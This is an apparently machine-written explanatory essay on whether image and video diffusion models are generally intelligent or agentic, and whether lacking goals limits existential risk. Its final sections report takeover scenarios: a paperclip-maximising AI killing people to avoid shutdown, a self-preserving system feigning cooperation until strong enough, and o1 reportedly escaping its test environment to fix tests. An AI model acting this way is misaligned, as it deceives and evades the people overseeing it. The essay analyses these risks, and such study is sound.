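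| Objects fall on the Moon | 50% |
| A burner heats a material | 25% |

A 50% success rate over twelve attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Among the failures, a falling glass landed without breaking and then righted itself, and two colliding objects paused on contact before an invisible force pushed them together. Veo 3 does well on reflections, which appear in many videos, and less well at predicting the consequences of a particular event. This suggests that it has learned what many physical events look like without learning general laws of motion.

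A language model rewrites prompts before they reach Veo 3, so some of the solutions may come from that model rather than the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the small Sudoku puzzles, where the success rate was 67%. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes or the symmetry problems from the picture alone, so the language model is unlikely to have supplied those answers. However, Gemini beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text.

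Later work has extended the maze result to other companies' models. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) tested several on five kinds of maze-like puzzle, using a vision-language model to score how well each video kept to the rules. On the basic mazes, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 3.9, the stronger version of Veo 3.1 scored 2.5 and the fast version scored 0.8. On puzzles with traps, Sora 2 stayed at 3.9 and the stronger Veo fell to 1.5. Veo is therefore not the only model that can solve mazes, but being newer does not guarantee that a model solves them reliably. Google DeepMind later found that worked examples improve video models' performance without any change to their weights, which is a more significant extension because it concerns learning.

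Di and colleagues object that the work on video generators doesn't compare them with specialist models on public benchmarks. This is a little unfair, since Wiedemer and colleagues report that Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, against 0.90 for the best specialist. But most of the 62 tasks in their broad survey have no such comparison. The claims have also become slightly more modest. The 2025 abstract of *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* says that video models "are on a path" to becoming general-purpose vision models, while the abstract on the ICML website says that they "may be".

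### Broad visual skill or general intelligence

Gabeur and colleagues think that generative training on images could lead to "Artificial General Intelligence from Vision". One reason to take this seriously is that language models began in much the same way. GPT-3, an early large language model, was worse than specialised systems at many tasks but could attempt nearly all of them from a prompt. Specialised systems later lost most of their advantage. Another reason is that the video model Veo 3 improved on Veo 2 very quickly.

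But these tasks don't each require a separate ability. Outlining objects, estimating depth and removing a background all depend on working out where surfaces are and which of them belong together. A network that has learned to do this in order to draw convincing scenes can do many such tasks once it has learned the required format. Nobody would call SAM 3 generally intelligent for outlining almost any object, even if it could also estimate depth and detect edges.

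Tasks that depend on something other than appearance are a better test, and the results on them are mostly weak. Veo 3 did worse than chance on rotations, and it completed a puzzle in the style of Chollet's ARC-AGI once in twelve attempts. The main exception is ReasonSeg, which includes tasks such as finding the source of dairy in a picture. This takes knowledge of what things are for, which Marcus's prompts about bicycles were meant to test and the models of 2022 seemed to lack. Nano Banana 2 has at least some of that knowledge. It is less clear that the knowledge came from learning to draw, since FLUX.2 dev scored less than a third as high and Nano Banana 2 belongs to a family of language models.

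These results fit the account of general intelligence as competence at a broad range of tasks better than any result from the drawing tests, though the tasks are all visual. Vision Banana's tuning is more interesting on Chollet's account because it looks like efficient learning. Prompting alone did not get usable surface normals from any generator, but adding a small share of new training data did. How efficient the learning was depends on how many examples the tuning used, which Gabeur and colleagues do not report, and on how much of the task was new to a network that had already learned to shade surfaces according to the direction they face.

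## What separates an image generator from an agent

An agent pursues a goal by choosing actions for their effects on the world. An ordinary text-to-image model hardly counts as an agent on any of the main accounts of agency, but a network of the same kind can become the core of one after fairly small changes. Tests of drawing and perception provide little evidence about agency, because a network could outline every object in a photograph without pursuing a goal.

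### Prediction, adaptation and degree

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) describes a person playing chess against a computer. She could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, which he calls the physical stance, or from its program, which he calls the design stance. With a good chess program, both take far too much work. She does better to assume that the computer has the goal of winning and information about the board, and to work out the most rational move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. On his account, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior.

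People are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett addresses the worry that the stance works on everything. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The stance correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett replies that we already knew this and chose the beliefs to fit, so the stance added no predictive power.

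Someone could predict an image generator's output fairly well by supposing that it wants to satisfy the prompt. The design stance works at least as well, since the network returns pictures like those that had similar captions in training. It also predicts the mistakes better. An agent rationally trying to satisfy the prompt would not draw trousers with three legs, but a network that only checks nearby pixels might. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett argues that an animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different sensations, and that a description of its physiology is unlikely to reveal the goal these behaviours share. An image generator produces very different pictures, but all by the same denoising procedure, so a description of the mechanism already shows what they have in common.

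Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that depends on cause and effect. A system is an agent if it would behave differently were its actions to have different effects. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

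$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, so that the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned of the change will head left, which makes it an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not one.

The test can also separate goals from means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would no longer adapt to changes in the ice, because its position matters only as a means of getting the cheese. It would still adapt to the cheese's location if its choice affected its chance of getting the cheese.

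A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it keeps switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues apply this reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The training process passes, but the finished network usually fails because its weights no longer change.

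Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase it:

- Underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: it affects the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective.
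- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another, or it predicts far ahead.

A search engine has less agency than a system that takes a topic, finds relevant papers online and writes a literature review. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but their actions affect only the intended product, so they are autonomous without being agents in this sense.

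Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn a similar idea into four scales from 0 to 5, for autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, highlights "temporal coherence" as a recent addition to the list of agent characteristics. It relates to a system's memory, which a plain image generator lacks.

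### How much depends on the observer

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on choices an observer makes. It starts from four conditions for agency: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to outside input in pursuit of that goal. It argues that each condition requires a prior choice that the system itself does not determine.

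An image generator illustrates most of these choices. We could draw the boundary around the denoiser, around the denoiser and a language model that rewrites its prompts, or around the whole company that keeps tuning it. The generator is adaptive if any change in output counts, since new prompts lead to new pictures, but not if the rule that turns prompts into pictures has to change, since that rule stays fixed. Goals are no easier to identify, because we can credit any system with some goal. We could say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

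Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They seem right that judging whether something is an agent requires a stated frame, and Kenton and colleagues agree that their own test depends on which variables the model of the situation includes. But Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. Someone who wants to know whether a product will resist a change in its instructions has good reason to draw the boundary around the product rather than its manufacturer. Once they have drawn it, Dennett's point applies, and the answer is a matter of fact.

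### The causal test in three cases

First, consider a frozen image model, one whose weights no longer change, and treat the model alone as the system. Suppose its pictures appear on a faulty screen that swaps red and blue. A painter who knew about the fault and wanted viewers to see a red cube would paint a blue one. Prompted for a red cube, the model would still produce a red one, because it receives no information about the screen.

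This is slightly unfair, because the mouse also has to find out that the cheese has moved. A fairer test would describe the fault in the prompt. A system with a language model in front of the image generator might then work out that it should request a blue cube, and so pass this particular test. That success would be mostly due to the language model, which would have worked out the picture's effect.

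If we count ordinary training as part of the system, it is less clear whether the system is an agent. Training is goal-directed in a thin sense, with accurate noise estimates as the goal, because a different loss would have produced a different denoiser. But the effects of finished pictures on the world play no part in training. The developers collect the training pictures in advance, and the network's outputs don't change which picture comes next.

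Reward tuning, the second case, makes the finished picture count. Developers typically adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to maximise something like

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\, D(p_\theta, p_0)$$

where $r(x,c)$ is the score that a reward network gives to picture $x$ for prompt $c$. The second term penalises the tuned model $p_\theta$ for drifting too far from the original model $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the reward network began to favour muted colours, further tuning would make the pictures more muted. The tuning process therefore passes the causal test, with a high score as its goal. The model that customers receive is usually frozen again, and on its own it fails as before.

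How much this goal involves the outside world depends on where the scores come from. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than the user's actual clicks. Earlier researchers judged this design safe because they thought the system had no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the user model learned from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

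Tuning a generator with a reward network that learned from people's choices between pictures lets their reactions influence the generator in a similar way. This feedback is limited, because people only compare finished pictures and the tuning ignores whatever they do next. It would include more of their behaviour if a company tuned an advertisement generator every night on the previous day's sales. Each day's network would be frozen, but the generator and its nightly tuning together would adapt to whatever made people buy. Reward tuning is therefore a step towards agency, and the size of the step depends mostly on what the reward measures.

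The third case is a generator inside a robot's control loop. It receives camera pictures, outputs movements, and then receives new pictures showing the results. It can still fail the test for agency. Suppose someone swaps two cables so that the command for "left" moves the arm right. A frozen network that had learned to push a block left would keep sending the same command as the block moved the wrong way. It reacts to where things are but doesn't adapt when the effects of its commands change. Retraining on the rewired robot would fix this, so the robot passes only if its training counts as part of the system.

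A frozen network could pass without retraining if its input included enough recent history to reveal the swap and it had learned to use such evidence. Google DeepMind found that video models improve when a prompt contains worked examples, which makes this plausible, though those tests did not involve swapped controls.

The causal test and the graded accounts differ most about the robot. On the graded accounts, the robot has far more agency than an image generator because it moves objects directly, without a person in between. The causal test puts the two frozen networks in the same class. The graded accounts better describe what a machine can do to its surroundings, while the causal test better identifies what the machine, or the process that made it, is aiming for.

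### Denoising as a search

One could object that an image generator pursues a goal every time it runs, since repeated denoising looks like a search for a picture that fits the prompt. The mathematics gives the objection some support. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, point out that a denoising step can be read as a noisy version of

$$x' = x - \gamma \nabla E(x)$$

which is gradient descent, the standard way to search for a minimum. Here $E$ is an energy that is low where the data are probable, $\gamma$ is the size of the step, and the noise estimate stands in for the gradient. The process also seems to fit a definition by Flint that Kenton and colleagues quote, in which an optimising system "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations".

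The earlier example, in which four denoising steps move a number from −1.2 towards 0.8, is enough to test this. If only one picture fits the prompt, a perfect denoiser always estimates $v = (x_t - 0.8)/t$. The table shows an undisturbed run, one in which something lowers the number by 0.4 after the first step, and one in which a fault adds a quarter of $v$ instead of subtracting it.

| Steps completed | Undisturbed | Knocked off course | Steps reversed |
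|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.47 | −2.53 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | −4.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −9.2 |

The process recovers completely from the disturbance, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window. When the effect of each step is reversed, the process keeps moving away from the target, just as a room's temperature would if its thermostat controlled a cooler instead of a heater. A real denoiser would behave less neatly so far outside its training range, but it couldn't detect the reversal either. By the causal test, denoising is therefore a self-correcting process but not an agent.

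The search also takes place entirely within the picture. It is complete once it reaches 0.8, whatever happens to the picture afterwards. Some reward-tuning methods treat each denoising step as an action and the finished picture's score as the reward. Such tuning could teach a network to compensate for reversed steps, but the network would still act only on a grid of numbers.

The objection is right that diffusion involves a search, but that search does not amount to agency. Diffusion is easy to build into an agent because the same search produces a plan when the grid holds movements instead of colours.

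### Generality and agency vary independently

A system can handle many kinds of task without pursuing a goal, or persistently pursue a goal while handling only one kind of task. The table gives an example of each combination. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the last three systems, and the ratings for the image generator are estimates based on their definitions.

| System | Combination | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
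|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image model | Narrow, little agency | 1 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | More general, little agency | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | Narrow, more agency | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | More general, more agency | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The Waymo car rates higher than the Claude model on autonomy and efficacy, although it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 has the same generality rating as the Claude model and lower ratings on everything else. Both language models are old, but the comparison does not depend on how capable they were. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, has an even lower generality rating of 1 but still gets a 3 for autonomy.

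Goal complexity is the hardest rating to settle for an image generator. A system at level 0 pursues no goal and is not an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 because it could respond sensibly to complicated requests, even though it did nothing more after replying. By that generous standard, a model that draws ten objects in specified places would also rate above 0. The scale seems to measure how difficult a request is at least as much as how persistently a system pursues it.

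Under two definitions, general intelligence and agency are not completely independent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as one dimension of agency, so on their account a more general system automatically has more agency. Only the ratings on their other three dimensions therefore count as agency here. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence applies only to agents, so by their definition a system that pursues nothing cannot be generally intelligent.

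If generality means competence at a broad range of tasks, generality and agency are easy to separate at the levels in the table. They are harder to separate near the top of the scale, because the full range of human work includes jobs like managing a building project, which nobody can do by answering one question at a time.

### From pictures to plans and movements

Researchers have turned diffusion models into parts of agents by adding observations, actions, feedback and an objective, though not always all four.

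| System | Observations | Actions | Feedback | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image model | The prompt only | None | None | None after training |
| Reward-tuned image model | The prompt only | None | Scores, during tuning | A high score, during tuning |
| Diffuser | Current state | Part of each plan | New state, when it replans | A reward or goal from outside |
| Diffusion Policy | Camera pictures | Movements | New pictures after each batch of movements | None stated; it imitates people |
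| Video model in robot control | Camera pictures | From an added network or output | New pictures | An instruction, or a score for predicted outcomes |

Diffuser, which Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced, denoises a whole plan at once. The plan is a grid with one column for each moment, and each column holds the expected state of the world and the action to take. To pursue a reward, the system works as follows:

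1. It observes the current state and fills the grid with noise.
2. It denoises the grid in many steps. At each step, a second network that predicts total reward shifts the plan towards a higher prediction.
3. After each step, it overwrites the first column's state with the real current state, so that the plan starts from where things are.
4. It executes the first action, observes the new state and starts again.

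In symbols, if $\mu$ is the denoiser's estimate of the next, slightly cleaner plan, the system draws that plan from a bell curve centred on

$$\mu + \alpha\, \Sigma\, \nabla J(\mu)$$

where $J$ is the predicted reward, $\Sigma$ is the spread of the curve and $\alpha$ sets how strongly reward influences the plan. This closely resembles the way guidance strengthens the effect of a prompt. If the objective is a place to reach, no reward network is needed. The system fixes the first and last states and fills in everything between them, as an image editor fills a hole in a photograph.

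The diffusion network itself has no objective in either version. It learns which sequences of states and actions are plausible. When the goal changes, the same network, together with its guide, produces a different plan without retraining. They would not adapt if the controls were swapped, because the network learned the effects of actions during training.

Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on records of a controller wandering between random points in a maze, then gave it a specific destination. On a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert, Diffuser averaged 119.5 and the best other method averaged 47.0. When the destination changed in every episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 and that other method scored 16.9. In simulated block stacking, where 100 is a perfect result, Diffuser averaged 54.4 and the better of two other methods averaged 8.1. But in simulated walking and running,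 Diffuser's average of 77.5 was close to those of several other methods.

The maze results are evidence of planning more than of full agency, because Diffuser carried out each plan in those tests from beginning to end without replanning. The plans were partly recombinations of training paths. For example, a version trained only on straight paths could join two of them into a V. As in a patch mosaic, each denoising step only makes neighbouring parts consistent, but many steps together produce a coherent whole.

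Diffusion Policy, by Chi and colleagues, adapts an image generator to control a robot, with two main changes. The network outputs a sequence of robot movements instead of an image, and it is conditioned on recent camera pictures instead of a prompt. It learns from people's demonstrations, using the usual training objective of estimating noise.

A diffusion model controlling a robot generates a sequence of movements. The robot executes part of the sequence, perhaps eight movements out of sixteen, then takes new pictures, and the model generates another sequence. If the robot executed all sixteen, it would react slowly when something slipped. If the model replanned after every movement, the robot could waver between two equally good plans. To push a T-shaped block from below, for example, a robot can go round it on the left or the right, but an average of the two routes would run into the block.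 Diffusion suits this problem because it can represent both routes and generate one of them, just as an image generator produces one of many possible blue birds.

Across 15 tasks, Diffusion Policy improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9%. On real robots, ten denoising steps took about a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card, fast enough for continuous control. The robots' tasks included folding a shirt and using two arms to work an egg beater. Unlike a reward-tuned image model, Diffusion Policy has observations, actions and feedback, but the basic method has no reward or goal. The network reproduces behaviour that served the goals of the people who gave the demonstrations.

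A third route uses a video model to predict what will happen before the robot moves. In one design, the model generates a video of the task being completed, starting from the current camera picture, and a second network works out which movements would lead from each frame to the next. In another, the model predicts the outcome of each of several possible actions, and the system takes the action with the best-scoring outcome. The second design comes closest to the definition of an agent because it explicitly chooses actions for their predicted effects. If the predictor also learned from the robot's recent experience, the system could adapt to swapped cables and pass the causal test.

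When a system chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, a strong planner exploits the predictor's errors, as Janner and colleagues describe. Suppose a robot considers 100 actions and only one would work. The predictor correctly forecasts success for that one, but also wrongly forecasts it for 5% of the others. About six actions look successful, so a system that picks among them has about a one in six chance of being right. Janner and colleagues saw something like this when they used Diffuser only as a predictor and left the choice of actions to a conventional planner, which did no better than acting at random. Veo 3's mistakes about falling objects suggest that current video models would give a planner many errors to exploit.

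A newer design trains the video network itself to output movements, so it needs no separate planner. Black Forest Labs did this in 2026 with the robot version of FLUX 3. The company had to add records of robot actions, an output for movements and a loop that feeds new camera images back to the network. Nearly all of the training compute still went to predicting video, so learning to act seems to have taken only a small share.

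## Whether a lack of agency limits existential risk

A lack of agency makes an image generator safer in one respect, because a system without goals will not resist being corrected or switched off. But people can still misuse the generator, its pictures can damage public life, and engineers can build it into a system that does pursue goals. These dangers are not necessarily existential risks. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) reserves the term for outcomes that would bring human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and most serious harms fall far short of that.

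### The argument and its premises

The argument from non-agency to safety runs as follows:

1. AI can cause an existential catastrophe only by pursuing goals that conflict with human interests.
2. An image diffusion model pursues no goals.
3. Therefore an image diffusion model poses no existential risk.

The claim that an image model pursues no goals is well supported for an ordinary frozen model, which fails the causal test for agency. It is weaker for a generator that a company keeps retuning on people's reactions, though even then the goal is only to get a high score for a picture. Most of the dispute is therefore about the word "only" in the first premise.

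The conclusion is also stronger than it sounds. Kasirzadeh points out that "risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its cost. If it means probability, the existential risk that a model adds is

$$\Delta = P(\text{catastrophe with the model}) - P(\text{catastrophe without it})$$

and "no existential risk" means that $\Delta$ is zero or less. A thing can raise the probability of a disaster without choosing anything, as ice on a road does.

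This argument is narrower than the claim that any AI without goals is safe, however capable it becomes. A pocket calculator has no goals, but it is harmless mainly because it only does arithmetic. An image generator may likewise be safe mainly because it only makes pictures. If so, its safety would be no evidence about the safety of a goalless system that could answer any question in biology.

### Why goals matter

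The best-known scenarios of AI catastrophe all involve an agent. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system far more intelligent than people has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone because people could switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. The scenario relies on the ideas that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals.

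This reasoning does not apply to a system without a goal, such as a frozen denoiser, which has nothing to achieve by staying switched on. Its mistakes may still do harm, but they are easier to correct than those of an agent, which might hide its faults. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a self-preserving system weaker than humanity would have good reason to seem cooperative until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

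Bengio and colleagues think that an AI needs three properties to pose an existential risk: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. An image generator has little of any of these properties, since it can only produce images and its competence is mostly visual.

An image generator's lack of goals is slightly less clear by their standard. They say a classifier trained on log-likelihood has no preference, but one trained to give a class twice its natural weight does. Developers tune many image generators to produce pictures that people like, which gives those generators a preference in the same minimal sense. The safety of these models therefore depends partly on their limited capabilities.

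Bengio and colleagues claim only that removing any one of the three properties would address most forms of loss of control, and they treat deliberate misuse as a separate danger. Even the most developed case for worrying about goals therefore leaves open other routes to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh suggests that goals may have come to seem essential partly because past discussion of sudden AI catastrophes centred on reinforcement learning and on models of an agent acting in an environment.

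### Tool AI and the pressure to build agents

If goals are the main danger, developers could try to build capable systems without them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in 2012 in a passage that Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought a generally intelligent tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, since it would have no reason to trick its user. He expected general intelligence to arrive in this form because almost all existing software worked that way.

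The plan depends on people checking what the tool proposes. *Tools versus agents* describes a tool that, when asked to prevent human suffering, offers two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. Anyone would see the problem with the first plan, but a summary of a subtler plan might leave out its drawback, a point Gwern credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong.

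People also check less as they come to trust a tool, and their checks can do more harm than good. In Gwern's account of chess between human-computer teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The first of Gwern's two main objections is economic. Suppose people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest of it $k$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

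$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If people account for half the time a process takes, AI that is ten times faster speeds up the whole process 1.8 times, and AI that is a thousand times faster speeds it up just under twice. Further improvements in the AI barely help until somebody takes the people out of the process. Gwern applies this to high-speed share trading and argues that armies face similar pressure. Ordinary users want agents too, since a person who asks for directions mostly wants to reach the destination.

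The industry has largely moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers want. Its example is OpenAI's language model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. None of these works describes a comparable case involving an image generator.

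The economic pressure to add agency is weaker for image generation than for most tasks, because someone who wants an illustration needs nothing more once it is finished. The pressure is stronger when the picture is a means to something else. An advertiser, for instance, has a reason to let a generator adjust its images in response to sales figures without waiting for approval.

Gwern gives more weight to the second objection, that agents will become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to learn from and how much computation to spend on a problem. This argument is weaker than the first. It counts a network's use of attention as a kind of action, but attention doesn't lead image generators to pursue anything outside the picture. The robot version of FLUX 3 also suggests that agency can be added late, since nearly all of its training compute went to predicting video.

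Even if Gwern is right on both points, a tool is no more dangerous while it remains a tool. But his essay does undermine the hope that people will be content to leave it as one.

### A collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a different way AI could become very capable without becoming a single agent. AI could develop as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a limited task. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand until it covers everything a superintelligent agent could do. Agents would be one product among many. A translation service, for example, could surpass every human translator without having any aims beyond translating. A text-to-image model fits the description of a limited service well.

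In *Comments on CAIS* ("comprehensive AI services"), Richard Ngo replies that such an arrangement faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also expects companies to remove people to save time and money. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them. The separate systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value.

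Ngo nevertheless thinks that a superintelligent collection of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a superintelligent agent. He and Drexler agree that agency adds to the danger. They disagree mostly about how long a world of separate services would last and how much the collection as a whole would behave like an agent.

Drexler accepts that services might develop agent-like behaviour when people connect them, since "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents". The checklist system that Mun and colleagues built around FLUX.2 klein is a small, harmless example. The image model itself does not pursue the checklist, but the whole system checks its results and corrects them until it reaches a target or stops without reaching it. The target here is only a better picture, but engineers could build the same kind of loop around a service that sends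 emails or buys shares.

### Scientist AI and the problem of plans

The most detailed proposal for a powerful system without goals is the Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues. Its world model generates causal theories that explain the available observations, and weights each one by its plausibility and its fit to the data. Its inference machine then uses these theories to estimate $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability that an answer $Y$ is correct given a question and its context $X$. The system keeps no memory between questions.

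Like a Scientist AI, an ordinary image generator keeps no memory between requests. But many different pictures are correct for the prompt "a blue bird", whereas a Scientist AI is supposed to have exactly one correct probability for each question. Bengio and colleagues want this because a hidden goal could influence any choice among correct answers.

Forecasts that affect what they predict create this kind of freedom. Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 5%. If it gives 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so a system that cared about the outcome could pick the one it preferred. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for the probability in an imaginary world where nobody sees the forecast. Only one answer is correct there,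 because the forecast has no effect on the bank.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" predicts that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its estimates would get closer to the unique correct answers. However, the paper is a research plan and reports no working Scientist AI.

Requests for plans are the hardest case for such a design. A predictor doesn't need goals of its own to describe what someone with a goal would do. Gwern thought this danger mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. Suppose a user asks for a plan to achieve something difficult, and the system samples from plausible plans that are likely to work. It could do this by the same rule as an image generator with guidance, with plans in place of pictures:

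$$p(\text{plan})\; p(\text{success} \mid \text{plan})^{\,w}$$

In an invented example, 1% of plausible plans are reckless. Reckless plans succeed half the time, and careful plans succeed once in a thousand attempts. With a weight $w$ of 1, about 83% of the sampled plans are reckless. With a weight of 2, more than 99.9% are. Selecting for success is enough to produce reckless plans, even though the system has no preference for recklessness. The result depends on the figures. If careful plans succeeded as often as reckless ones, reckless plans would stay at 1% of the sample.

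Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of dangerous intermediate goals could return when users ask for plans, even though nothing rewards the system for success. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI itself is an especially useful resource for its owner, so the best plan may be to let it act. A user can also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it and reporting what happened.

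Bengio and colleagues' main safeguard is a second copy of the Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that an answer will cause harm. The system would withhold the answer if that probability exceeded a set limit. The safeguard only works if the people running the system choose to use it, and the researchers say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements.

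An AI without goals could still produce dangerous plans, which is a strong objection to the claim that such AI is always safe. But the objection applies only weakly to today's image generators. A picture can contain a written plan or a diagram, but in the GenOlympiad tests, models known to use diffusion did very badly on prompts that required them to work something out. Diffuser does generate plans by diffusion, but researchers tested it on mazes, block stacking and simulated walking.

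### Misuse depends on what the model makes

Sexual deepfakes show that a generator without goals can cause serious harm. A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude picture of them. The intent to harm comes from the user, and the app makes it easy to carry out. Victims can face humiliation, harassment or blackmail, and copies of the picture may circulate for years.

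The European Union has prohibited nudification apps since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The prohibition was added by an amendment to the EU's AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An app that makes such pictures is just as harmful whether or not it counts as an agent.

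These abuses are serious enough to justify a ban even if they have no connection to human extinction. But even if they became far more common, they would not by themselves end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so they are not a counterexample to the claim that existential catastrophe requires an AI with goals.

Diffusion models that generate things other than images might be dangerous even without agency. Researchers also use them to design proteins, the molecules that carry out many of the functions of living cells. Broadly, such a model removes noise from a molecular structure instead of a grid of colours, and its conditioning may specify a shape or function instead of a scene. It has no more agency than Stable Diffusion. But while a picture affects the world mostly through the people who see it, a laboratory can turn a protein design into a physical substance, which might be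 a useful medicine or, if someone misuses the model, something harmful.

Turning a protein-design model's output into a weapon would take skill and equipment, and a design that looks good on a computer may not work. The nearest example in Kasirzadeh's paper comes from drug discovery, where the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals studied whether its methods could also produce toxic compounds. Kasirzadeh takes this as a warning that machine learning, combined with specialist knowledge, can make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop. Even a very toxic compound would not threaten humanity as a whole, but biological threats that spread are a more plausible route to catastrophe than any picture. Bengio and colleagues list bioweapon design among the possible misuses of their own goalless system.

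The image model and the protein model both lack goals, yet people could do very different kinds of damage with them. How dangerous a generator is therefore depends on what kind of output it produces, how accurate it is, and who has access to it, as well as on whether it has agency.

A defender of the original argument could reply that when someone misuses an AI, the person causes the catastrophe and the AI is only an instrument. This reply defends the claim about goals by narrowing what counts as AI causing a catastrophe, so the conclusion has to narrow in the same way. If a model makes it easier for someone to cause a catastrophe, $\Delta$ is above zero whoever is to blame, and a government deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know $\Delta$.

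### Gradual damage to society

Catastrophe might also come without anyone planning it. Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risk, a sudden disaster such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the second kind to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

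Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people can no longer tell authentic records from synthetic ones. Surveillance has spread, automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because people no longer trust what they see or hear, governments cannot restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

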